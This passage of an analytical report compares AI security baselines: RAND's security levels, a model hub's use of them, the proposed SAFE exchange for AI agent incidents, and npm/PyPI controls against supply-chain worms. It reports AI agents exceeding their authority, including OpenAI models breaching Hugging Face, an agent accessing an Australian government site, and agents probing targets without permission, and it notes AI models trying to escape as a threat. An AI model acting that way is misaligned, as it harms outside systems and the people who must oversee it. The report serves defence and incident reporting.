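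The higher levels would slow research. Each Weight Enclave has to fit within a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these requirements may rule out training one model across several sites. RAND's experts also disagreed about how much inconvenience was worthwhile. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as sharply about limits on output, which some considered a very useful protection with little disruption to normal work and others considered ineffective and harmful.

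RAND replies that restricted software can let people work with weights they cannot copy, which reduces the conflict between security and productivity. Thiergart and colleagues answer that everyday experiments can stay outside the enclaves, and say they may change a requirement if shown evidence against it. The draft does not estimate what any of this would cost. A laboratory that moved to SL5 alone would also be delayed while its rivals were not, which helps explain why the task force is preparing an option instead of asking for immediate adoption. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories could do much more and should be required to.

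Nobody has shown that laboratories at higher security levels lose fewer models. The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people (its conclusion says 31), 18 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the attack routes. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

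RAND argues that a purely empirical method would be worse, because states keep their best attacks secret and data on detected attacks would understate the threat. RAND also rejected any expert opinion that known cases contradicted. This defence is good for SL4 and SL5 but less convincing for the lower levels, where attackers are common and insurers already collect data on which controls accompany fewer claims. Even at the highest levels, a laboratory could gather some evidence by paying skilled teams to try to steal its weights. RAND includes such attempts in SL4, and they would at least show whether the controls resist those teams.

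Laboratories could then keep the results to themselves. They have good reason to, because a detailed account of a company's defences helps attackers, and RAND accepts that some information can't responsibly be shared outside the company. RAND hoped that a common scale would let a company tell policymakers how secure it is without revealing how it protects itself. That only works if someone independent confirms the level, but the SL5 draft lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager approve the company's own facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list this self-attestation as an open question. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, although he was speaking generally about models' capabilities and safety measures, not about RAND's levels.

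The scale also covers a narrow range of threats. RAND left out attacks that alter a model or make it unavailable, as well as the misuse of legitimate access. The SL5 draft adds protection against alteration and disruption, and covers research secrets too. It also lists AI models that try to escape as a threat, but postpones measures designed specifically for them. The draft says the defences against states should help here, which is probably right, since a network with no outside connection would have given OpenAI's models no route to Hugging Face. But none of the 43 controls requires a laboratory to have a plan for warning another company if something does get out.

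### What a model hub can use

RAND excludes published models from its scale because guarding individual copies of something anyone can download is pointless. The SL levels therefore fit a hub badly. A hub exists to send large files quickly to strangers, so capping outgoing data, isolating the network or reducing the number of copies would defeat its purpose. For public models, a hub has to ensure that nobody tampers with the files. Secrecy matters mainly for users' private models and the hub's own credentials.

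Several controls still apply when the aim is to prevent tampering with weights rather than theft. The last column of the table is inference, since neither RAND nor the task force wrote these measures for hubs.

| Control | Use in a laboratory | Possible use on a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | Operations on weights and their keys | Staff changes to published files, signing keys and the hub's own code |
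| Only tested and signed code | Software with access to the weights | Build systems, and the packages that users install to download models |
| Hardware security keys for logins | Access to sensitive systems | Accounts of staff and of widely used publishers |
| Separate staging area for outside data | Training data and other inputs | Uploaded datasets and models |

Staff access and build systems matter because a mistake at a hub can affect its many users. Requiring two people to approve every change to the hub's code would help contain an intruder who gained write access to it, as the one in July did, or who took over one employee's account. Protecting credentials matters at least as much. RAND lists the exploitation of exposed credentials among its 38 routes, and the July intruder used them to move between systems.

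The staging area comes closest to addressing the weakness that let the intruder in. Under AC-4 in the SL5 draft, outside data must wait in an area physically separate from internal systems until it passes screening. A hub could process uploads in the same kind of area, with no access to production credentials. However, the draft lets data through once it passes screening, and acknowledges that current detection can't cope with sophisticated attackers. It also calls for staff to review at least a sample of flagged data, which would be a heavy burden for a hub whose scanners already raise far more false alarms than staff could check. A hub would do better to isolate uploads whenever it processes them, whatever the scan result.

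RAND's classes of attacker apply to model hubs more easily than its security measures do. A state might find it worthwhile to alter one popular model, so a large hub has reason to ask which attackers it can withstand. It would need a new list of attack routes, covering tampering instead of theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) already adapts the method to the research know-how behind models, and identifies 44 attack routes and its own five security levels. A version for hubs would have to start from the files they publish and the accounts that can change them.

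## The proposed SAFE exchange for AI security incidents

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would confidentially collect records of accidents involving AI agents and look for controls that repeatedly fail. These accidents should be easier to study than attacks, because the company that ran the agent often has a record of what it did. Many attacks stay secret, which is partly why RAND relied on expert judgement. SAFE is still a draft, and the laboratories with the most to report have not joined the group behind it.

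### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. It began with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members include Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Intel and Hugging Face, as well as companies that mainly use AI, such as Visa and BlackRock. Nvidia announced the alliance, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, now runs it. The members also share security tools, and OMG! Ubuntu lists Hugging Face's safetensors format among the early contributions.

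In October, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Irregular's faulty test had affected the same four laboratories, and OpenAI's models had carried out the July breach. If SAFE had existed in 2026 with its present members, it would have lacked the operator's account of both incidents.

The laboratories' reasons are unclear. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance. When asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies, which leaves open whether OpenAI had applied. He also said that Nvidia wanted to get ahead of a debate in Washington about regulating AI, including open models. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance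 calls open models foundational to secure AI. A laboratory that sells closed models may not want to endorse that view just to exchange incident reports.

### What members would report and when

Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for public comment on 4 August and cited NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an example the industry could learn from.

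According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, an event would count as an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. Operators would have to report even if they had believed that the target was a simulation, which was the mistake behind the Irregular incident.

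These categories mostly concern harm to outsiders. In *SAFE Explained*, Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga argues that the scope should be wider, because most AI activity happens inside a company's own systems. For example, an agent that deleted the database of the company using it would not clearly fall under any of the three. A wider scope would bring in more lessons but also many more reports. The narrow scope fits the main concern of connected platforms, which is damage that spreads from one to another.

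After an incident, members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, including the instructions given to the agent, a step-by-step trace of its actions, the tools it used, its accounts and permissions, and any human approvals. Much of this evidence comes from the harness, the software around a model that lets it take actions. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder.

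Recording the evidence SAFE asks for is feasible at scale, at least for a large company. Uber has a system that reconstructs what agents did in more than 200,000 sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Other companies may be able to reconstruct far less. Mitiga's co-founder Ariel Parnes suggests that security staff imagine an agent went rogue yesterday and ask how much of SAFE's evidence they could produce. Mitiga sells tools for collecting such evidence, but the exercise costs nothing and would show a company where it has no logs.

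SAFE's analysts would then look for failures that recur across reports and recommend controls against them. If seven of a year's twelve reports involved access tokens that stayed valid for months, SAFE could recommend tokens that expire within an hour and publish a test that tries to log in with an older one. The draft proposes reusable tests like this, along with detection rules and model configurations. A test would also help with a weakness of the published control lists, because an assessor could run it on a company's systems instead of reading its token policy.

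### An invented case

A laboratory is testing an agent's hacking skills. The agent finds a model hub employee's token and uses it to read two customers' private models. On a Thursday, the hub's staff notice the strange logins and trace them to the laboratory. The table assumes that both organisations are SAFE members and that every deadline runs from that day. The deadlines come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

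| Deadline | Step in the draft | What happens in this case |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations | The hub alerts the laboratory, which checks whether its agent reached any other service and warns those it finds |
| 72 hours (Sunday) | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | The hub tells the owners of the two private models |
| Four business days (Wednesday) | Send SAFE an initial confidential report | The laboratory describes what the agent did, and the hub adds its login records |
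| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report when appropriate | The laboratory publishes an account but leaves out a flaw that another service has not yet fixed |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs | The laboratory reports that its tests no longer have internet access, and the hub that its tokens now expire within an hour |

If the laboratory were not a member, SAFE would receive only the hub's report. SAFE's analysts could learn that someone had used a stolen token, but not where the agent found it, what instructions the agent had, or whether anyone at the laboratory had noticed. The four large laboratories are outside the alliance, so this version of the case is more likely.

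None of the five deadlines covers cancelling the token, and the ten American practices don't set a deadline for it either. The evidence file could also be dangerous, because the evidence members preserve would include credentials. The hub would need to cancel the token before anyone stored a copy.

All the deadlines also depend on someone discovering the incident. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. SAFE's deadlines could have shortened the delay after August but not the two months before it. A company might even be slower to search its old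 logs if every discovery triggered several deadlines, so a baseline would have to require regular searches as well as prompt reports.

### Progress since August

The alliance invited comments on GitHub. At the launch, Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but it was too early then to judge the response. There seems to be no published summary of the comments. In early September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as its current request for comments.

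Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, joined the alliance in September, and GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced GitLab's membership on 19 October. Neither the alliance nor its members appear to have announced a revised draft, a formal adoption or a first report. Membership is therefore not yet evidence that a company has adopted SAFE or that it would report incidents on time.

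Tech.eu asked Weatherford whether the alliance was only symbolic, given that its members compete. He pointed to the number of participants, but acknowledged that companies would always ask whether sharing was good for them. The number of participants is a poor answer because a hundred members that never test a hacking agent would contribute less to SAFE than one laboratory that tests them every day.

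### Aviation's confidential reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has operated in the United States since the 1970s. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes his own report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another transmission had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of a busy airspace, so he thought he had permission to enter. Nobody was hurt, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision on another day.

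Reporting promptly also protected him, because the Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for inadvertent violations that pilots report within ten days. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026), in a technology vendor's newsletter, compares this arrangement with SAFE's. The table draws on that comparison and on Accascina's essay.

| | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
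| Who receives reports | NASA, which neither regulates pilots nor employs them | An exchange that the alliance's members would set up, with independent governance promised |
| Identity of the reporter | NASA removes it before anyone else sees the report | Removal is a principle, with no system yet |
| Protection from penalties | Yes, for inadvertent violations | None |
| Cases without protection | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offences | Not applicable |
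| What the public sees | A database without names, and regular safety bulletins | Preliminary reports when appropriate, and possibly recommendations and tests |

The evidence that people use ASRS is strong, but the evidence that their reports made flying safer is much weaker. TinyFish counts more than a million reports and Mitiga roughly two million. TinyFish also says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. Mitiga credits ASRS with safety improvements across the industry but names none, and Mitiga, TinyFish and Accascina cite no study of changes in practice or accident rates. Such a study would be difficult because aircraft, training and air traffic control all changed over the same decades.

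The bulletins show that lessons from one pilot's mistake can reach every other pilot, which AI companies have not matched. But ASRS is better evidence that people will report when they are protected than that reporting prevents accidents. SAFE would copy the reporting without the protection, so even the evidence that people will report may not apply to it.

### Legal risk and confidentiality

The lack of protection matters because keeping evidence for SAFE could expose a company to legal costs. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A lawyer suing a company could therefore demand the logs the company had preserved for SAFE. If no outsider noticed a near miss, the company could avoid this risk by not reporting it.

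According to Axios, the alliance is relying on security teams' habit of sharing information about threats. Teams do share this information, but mostly about attacks by outsiders, in which their own company is the victim. A laboratory that reported its own agent would be describing its own fault. In the July breach, Hugging Face would have been reporting as the victim and OpenAI as the laboratory at fault.

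Parnes argues that SAFE can work only as a system for learning, not for disclosure. He points to the US securities regulator's rule that companies disclose serious incidents within four days, which he thinks encourages them to share the minimum. He expects engineers rather than lawyers to shape discussions in SAFE. However, the draft also sets a deadline of four business days and asks for a public report within a month, and a company with no legal protection would probably have its lawyers review what it submits for each.

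AI companies would struggle to win immunity like that of pilots. In a comment on Accascina's essay, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer it after a summer of containment failures. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without waiting for a report, while outsiders often know nothing of an AI incident until the company discloses it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. This defence is fair but modest, because a record with many omissions could mislead people about which failures are common.

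A narrower protection might be more acceptable. Lawmakers could protect reports of near misses but leave victims of actual breaches free to sue, much as ASRS does not protect people who report accidents. This would suit SAFE's most distinctive purpose, which is to collect near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said these would be the most valuable reports because nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. He added that the existing system for reporting software flaws suits agents poorly because there is often no patch to issue.

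Accascina accepts that the reports should be confidential, but he mainly wants their lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers but would not be the only judge of what was safe to publish. He argues that otherwise developers outside the alliance would keep repeating mistakes that members already understood. He also wants public institutions to help define what counts as an incident, whereas the draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers".

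### Reports to governments

Governments want to hear about incidents directly. In October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security said Singapore and other countries had asked the large AI companies to share details immediately. OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline. The practices that three US agencies published the same month also call for reports to government.

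A member of SAFE could therefore have to report one incident to the exchange, several governments and every victim, each with its own form and timetable. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE would respect existing legal duties, so a report to the exchange would not replace the other reports. The extra work would be hardest for small companies, where the same few people would have to write the reports and contain the agent during an incident.

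Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some governments want a thorough analysis first while others want to know at once. SAFE's sequence of a quick warning followed by fuller reports could satisfy both. Having governments accept the same forms would save work, and Accascina suggests that international bodies offer to align their formats with SAFE's. But a government whose systems were targeted, as Australia's were, would still want its own copy. SAFE's particular contribution would be to compare incidents across companies, including near misses that no law requires anyone to report.

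### Near misses as outcome data

Baselines for AI platforms lack evidence about outcomes partly because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a group of platforms averages two serious incidents a year and then adopts a baseline that halves the risk. It might have one incident the next year, but that year's figures couldn't show whether the baseline had worked. Even if the baseline had done nothing, there would be about a 40% chance of one incident or none, assuming incidents happen independently.

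If the same group recorded 60 near misses a year, a fall to 30 would be very hard to explain by chance. The group could learn in a year what might take decades to learn from serious incidents alone. This works only if near misses and serious incidents have similar causes and members report as fully after the change as before. An exchange could check the first condition by comparing which controls failed in the two kinds of report.

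The second condition is harder to meet. Reports to a new exchange would probably rise for several years as members join and learn what to look for, just as they do when a single firm improves its logging. Incident counts would be more informative if members also reported how much testing they did. Anthropic's review of its test runs included both numbers, which give a rate of about one run in 47,000 reaching a real system. If every member reported its runs this way, SAFE could compare rates between years and between companies that use different controls.

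SAFE would also need information about members that had no incidents. Suppose that 80% of reported incidents happened in test environments without internet access. If 95% of all test runs took place in such environments, the runs with internet access would have had nearly five times the incident rate, though the incident reports alone might suggest that cutting off the internet is useless. Incident reports can't supply the 95% figure, but an annual survey of every member's controls could. Insurers can make similar comparisons because they have information on clients that never file a claim.

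The draft's focus on recurring control failures would provide part of this. For each incident, analysts could record whether the relevant control was missing, misapplied, or working as intended but not enough. If the control was missing, a baseline might have helped. If it was misapplied, better checks would probably help more than another rule. If it worked as intended but was not enough, the baseline needs to change. After the July breach, outsiders had to infer these answers from what the two companies chose to publish.

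## What required controls did in software package registries

No group of AI platforms has followed a common baseline long enough to produce results. Package registries come closest to a real test. AI developers depend heavily on npm and PyPI, and both registries have imposed security controls on maintainers, the people who look after packages and publish new versions. They can do this because every release on a registry must go through its accounts and upload system. Since September 2025, a series of self-spreading attacks has tested these controls, mostly on npm.

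### Second login factors and stored tokens

npm first required a second login factor for its most popular packages. According to GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022), the company, which owns npm, enrolled the maintainers of the top 100 packages on 1 February 2022 and scheduled the top 500 for 31 May. It planned to add packages with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents later that year. GitHub had seen a series of takeovers of accounts without a second factor. PyPI went further, and since January 2024 has required a second factor from everyone who manages a package. npm made it the default for new packages in December 2025, but existing packages kept their old settings, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

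npm's two-factor requirement left a large gap. Many projects publish through an automated build system, which can't touch a security key, so npm let maintainers create access tokens that skip the second factor. Anyone who copies such a token can publish as the maintainer without logging in.

Second factors also differ in strength. A fake login page can trick a maintainer into entering a code from a phone app, but a passkey works only on the real site. According to heise online's *After major attack*, npm stopped letting maintainers set up app codes in October 2025 and said that existing users would soon have to switch.

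### Trusted publishing and provenance

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. PyPI introduced it in April 2023 and npm in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. Registries for several other programming languages have also added it. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains how it works on npm.

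1. The maintainer tells npm which code repository on GitHub, and which workflow file in it, may publish the package. A workflow file contains the instructions for an automated build.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
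4. The workflow publishes the package, and npm's software attaches a signed provenance record by default.

At launch, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) stated that trusted publishing credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused", but attackers disproved this within a year.

Estimates of provenance uptake depend on which packages researchers count. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) examined npm, PyPI and two other registries and found provenance on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found it on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. But that study included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excludes the many old or abandoned packages on a registry. Provenance is therefore more common among packages in active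 use than in the registry as a whole.

In November 2026 PyPI made release attestations easier to see. It now warns users when a project stops providing provenance, or when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026). Since July 2026 PyPI has also refused new files for releases more than 14 days old. This protects users who never look at warnings, because an intruder can no longer add a harmful file to an older version that people already trust.

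*Principles for Package Repository Security*, which OpenSSF and CISA published in February 2024, is the closest thing to a written baseline for registries. It sorts them into four maturity levels, from 0 to 3. A level 1 registry offers a second login factor and a way to report vulnerabilities. A level 2 registry requires the second factor for critical packages and warns users of known vulnerabilities. A level 3 registry requires the second factor from all maintainers and supports provenance records. By this scale, npm's 2022 rule was a level 2 measure and PyPI's is a level 3 measure. A high level is better evidence of what a registry offers than of what its maintainers do, because a registry can support provenance records even when few of its packages have them.

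### The npm worm and npm's response

On 14 September 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm that was spreading through npm. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how the worm stole a publishing token, listed every package the token could reach, added its own code to them and published them again. Installing these packages ran the worm, which searched the user's machine for more secrets. GitHub stopped the first wave by removing more than 500 compromised packages and blocking uploads that contained known traces of the worm. The second login factor had not prevented the attack because the worm published with a stolen token instead of logging in.

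GitHub then tightened npm's rules over the following year.

| Date | Change at npm | Who gets the protection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | New publishing tokens expire after 90 days at most, and after seven by default | Everyone |
| December 2025 | npm revokes all "classic" tokens, an older kind; a login lasts two hours | Everyone |
| May 2026 | Staged publishing: a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second factor | Maintainers who opt in |
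| June 2026 | An account becomes read-only for 72 hours after someone changes its e-mail address or uses a recovery code | Maintainers of high-impact packages |
| July 2026 | Version 12 of npm's software no longer runs packages' install scripts without permission | Users who update |
| July 2026 | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer change account settings | Everyone |
| January 2027 (target) | Those tokens can no longer publish directly | Everyone |

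Staged publishing separates permission to upload from permission to release. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that the build system puts the new version in a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it. Someone who stole only the build system's credentials could therefore upload a version but not release it.

The worm relied on install scripts to spread quickly. npm used to run these commands automatically whenever someone installed a package. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that users of npm 12 have to approve each script they want to run.

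### How later attacks got through

The second wave came in November 2025, before most of these changes, and was larger than the first. IT Pro's *Shai-Hulud malware is back with a vengeance* reported more than 700 compromised packages and 19,000 affected GitHub repositories. The 90-day limit already applied to new tokens. It makes old, forgotten tokens harmless, but it could not have helped much here because a worm can use a token as soon as it finds one.

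On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and published two malicious versions. Santos-Grueiro found that the project had used trusted publishing for earlier releases. This didn't prevent the attack, because the account could still publish without it.

Trusted publishing failed in May 2026 at TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. According to Akamai, the attackers proposed a change to the project's code, which automatically started a workflow. That workflow could write to a cache of files that later builds reuse, and the attackers put their own code there. Eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, and the normal release workflow loaded the cache. The attackers' code took identity tokens from the build machine's memory and exchanged them for publishing credentials. The credentials' short life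 didn't stop the attackers, whose code was already running in the build when npm issued them. The malicious packages carried valid provenance records, and the attack spread to packages linked to the AI company Mistral.

GitHub closed this route in June 2026 by preventing less trusted workflows from changing the shared cache. Attackers still had other ways in. In August, a worm called ChainDrop entered through stolen GitHub accounts, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. In September, someone with access to a maintainer's account rewrote a project's release workflow and published a malicious version through trusted publishing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes the security company CloudSEK: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The malicious code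 ran when the user started the program, so npm's new rule on install scripts would not have blocked it either.

ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* describes a worm that spread through 25 npm packages in October. Some packages had no install script but hid a command in a file that npm uses when it compiles a package. Version 12 of npm blocks both install scripts and these automatic builds by default. This rule would have helped against the worm, since the trick should work only on older versions or where the user has approved the build.

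Trusted publishing also had a design flaw. npm identified the approved repository by its name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub assigns to each repository. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish the package with valid provenance. Researchers at Bloom Security reported the flaw in June 2026 and, according to Help Net Security, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. Users of model hubs face the same danger when a stranger takes over an abandoned account name.

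Account rules don't stop an attacker who uploads harmful packages under a name of their own. *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (The Hacker News, February 2026) listed 19 such packages, several with names that imitated popular tools, such as "claud-code". npm has to find these by scanning. According to GitHub, maintainers publish over 30,000 packages a day, and hundreds contain malicious code. A person confirms each detection before npm acts, because wrongly blocking even 1% of uploads would disrupt hundreds of honest releases daily. Scanning still misses some malicious code. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the security company Aikido found an already documented version of the worm in four new releases.

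By November attackers were stealing credentials on GitHub itself, where many packages are built. *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) describes how an attacker used 4,837 hijacked accounts to plant a script that collected npm and PyPI credentials, cloud keys and keys for AI services. The script ran in at least 1,806 repositories and also collected the identity tokens that trusted publishing relies on. In some cases the attacker could use these tokens to gain access to the victim's cloud account that would survive a password change. A registry can't prevent this by changing its own login rules, since the weakness is on another platform.

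### Which comparisons are sound

GitHub's 2026 review of its changes matches each one to a step in a typical attack, but doesn't count attacks before and after. Such counts would be hard to interpret. Between the worm's September and November 2025 waves, npm added controls and the attackers improved the worm, and the November wave was bigger. Counts of the same attack can also differ widely. On 5 August 2026, TechRadar put ChainDrop at more than 1,300 packages, while *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) put it at just over 400.

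Comparing packages that had provenance with packages that didn't gives opposite results depending on the baseline. Santos-Grueiro collected every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026 and identified 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised. Of these, 17.5% had used provenance or trusted publishing before the attack. That share is well below the 51.4% of popular, regularly updated packages with provenance, which would suggest that provenance protects packages, but well above the 2.0% to 6.6% of all packages with it, which would suggest that it puts them at risk.

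Neither conclusion is justified. Attackers prefer popular packages, which are more likely to have provenance. Use of provenance also grew, so a package attacked in 2023 was less likely to have it than one attacked later. The figures also depend heavily on a few large attacks, two of which account for about half of the attacked packages with earlier provenance or trusted publishing. Santos-Grueiro gives a margin of error of 6.5% to 43.9% for the 17.5% figure.

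Of the 4,229 malicious versions in his advisory data, attackers released 119 (about 3%) through the projects' own trusted publishers. Trusted publishing can therefore fail, but estimating how often would also require knowing how many packages used it and for how long.

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. He then tested an optional rule in pnpm, an alternative to npm's own software, that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin (provenance) than an earlier one. The rule would have caught 17 of the 41 releases, all in packages that had published provenance before. However, the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding their own provenance, because the rule checks only whether provenance exists, not who it names.

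The rule also blocked the installation of 1.6% of the most popular packages, mostly because of a single legitimate release. In 2023 a maintainer of semver, a JavaScript package downloaded about a billion times a week, published a security fix for an older version by hand, without provenance. The rule flags that fix as a possible takeover, and 994 of the public projects that use the rule have made an exception for it.

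A simple delay did better in the same test. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. In July 2026 GitHub introduced a default delay of three days in Dependabot, its tool for updating packages, with an exception for security fixes. Delaying new releases is probably the best-supported control in the registry data, but the sample includes only attacks that somebody discovered, most of them quickly. Attackers can also make harmful code wait. Those behind the 19 packages in February delayed the second stage of their attack for at least 48 hours.

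npm's 2022 requirement would allow a better before-and-after study. A package with 1.1 million weekly downloads probably differs little from one with 900,000, but only the maintainers of the more popular one had to use a second factor (unless the other had 500 dependents). If account takeovers fell above the threshold and not below it, the requirement would be the likeliest reason. A researcher would need npm's own records of takeovers, including how the attacker got in.

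The direct effect of some controls can be established without statistics. Once npm revoked all classic tokens, nobody could publish with one, whether or not its owner had read the announcement. This does not show that attacks fell overall, since attackers could still use other tokens, stolen accounts and build systems.

### Scorecard and reported vulnerabilities

Researchers have also tested whether packages that follow good security practices have fewer flaws. They mostly use Scorecard, an OpenSSF tool that automatically scores a project's GitHub repository from 0 to 10 on each of 18 practices and gives it an overall score.

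Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, combined these scores with two public databases of vulnerabilities. Their sample was 2,422 packages, of which 1,833 came from npm and 589 from PyPI. They trained four statistical models to predict the number of reported vulnerabilities from the practices. Four practices mattered most:

- active maintenance
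- review of code changes by a second person
- protection of the main copy of the code against unapproved changes
- a published security policy

A fifth, fixing the exact versions of dependencies, also ranked highly, but Zahan and colleagues set it aside because Scorecard measured it badly.

The best of the four models explained only 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts between packages. Two others explained 9% and 11%, and the fourth did slightly worse than guessing the average for every package. In a fifth model, which used the overall score, each extra point was associated with about half a vulnerability more, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

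Popularity is one likely explanation. The packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads in a year, and widely used packages attract more people who look for flaws. Large projects also tend to have more developers, which earlier research had linked to more vulnerabilities. Zahan and colleagues could not adjust for either factor. Good practices may also increase the count. A security policy usually tells outsiders how to report a flaw, so a project that publishes one may receive reports that a project without one would miss.

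The sample also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, which can make careful packages look worse than careless ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 careful packages have no reported vulnerabilities and the other ten have three each, while 50 of 100 careless packages have none and the other 50 have two each. The careful packages average 0.3 vulnerabilities and the careless ones 1.0. If a study includes only packages with reports, those averages become three and two, and the careful packages appear to have more vulnerabilities.

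Zahan and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to adopt the four practices to improve security. The practices may well be good, but the study doesn't show that they improve security. A practice can be important to a prediction whether it is associated with more reported flaws or fewer.

*Assumptions to Evidence* (2025), a large study of npm packages, improves on earlier methods by using control variables to compare projects that are similar in other respects. This can reduce the distortion from popularity, but it can't fully separate the effect of a practice from the effect of the kind of team that chooses it. The same selection effect complicates comparisons of certified firms.

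Scorecard studies count accidental flaws in code written in good faith, so even a perfect one would provide little evidence about the worm, which used stolen credentials to publish harmful code. Branch protection and code review could stop an intruder from changing a project's source, but not from publishing directly with a stolen token.

### Features of effective controls, and how far hubs share them

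The npm changes that reached everyone were the ones GitHub imposed or switched on by default. InfoQ (2026) observed that these were moderate, while the strongest protections, staged and trusted publishing, remained optional and unevenly adopted. GitHub has reason to be careful about requiring them. A maintainer of Electron, a framework for desktop applications, told the security company Socket that the project would have to move more than 50 packages to trusted publishing, although he supported the change. Other maintainers are volunteers who might stop publishing updates.

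A registry can get around this difficulty by making the safer option the default while still allowing the riskier one. By September 2026, each new trusted publishing arrangement on npm could stage releases by default, while maintainers needed an extra permission to publish directly, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

Software that loads models already has some comparable defaults, such as PyTorch's restricted loader. Like npm 12, the restricted loader protects only people who update and leave it on.

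Hubs have done less to retire older, less safe options. axios had adopted trusted publishing, but an attacker still published from a stolen account because the older publishing method remained available. Similarly, most model repositories that added a safetensors file still offer the old pickle file. npm eventually revoked its classic tokens, and hubs could refuse new pickle uploads and later serve old ones only to users who explicitly ask for them.

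Provenance on npm spread partly because trusted publishing adds it without any work by the maintainer. Hugging Face's automatic conversion to safetensors succeeded for the same reason. Signing a model still takes an extra step by the publisher, which a hub could remove by signing at upload with the identity of the publisher's account. The signature would be only as trustworthy as the account, as the GHAPPIER attack showed. The hub would therefore also have to require a strong second factor and a fresh approval for each release of a popular model.

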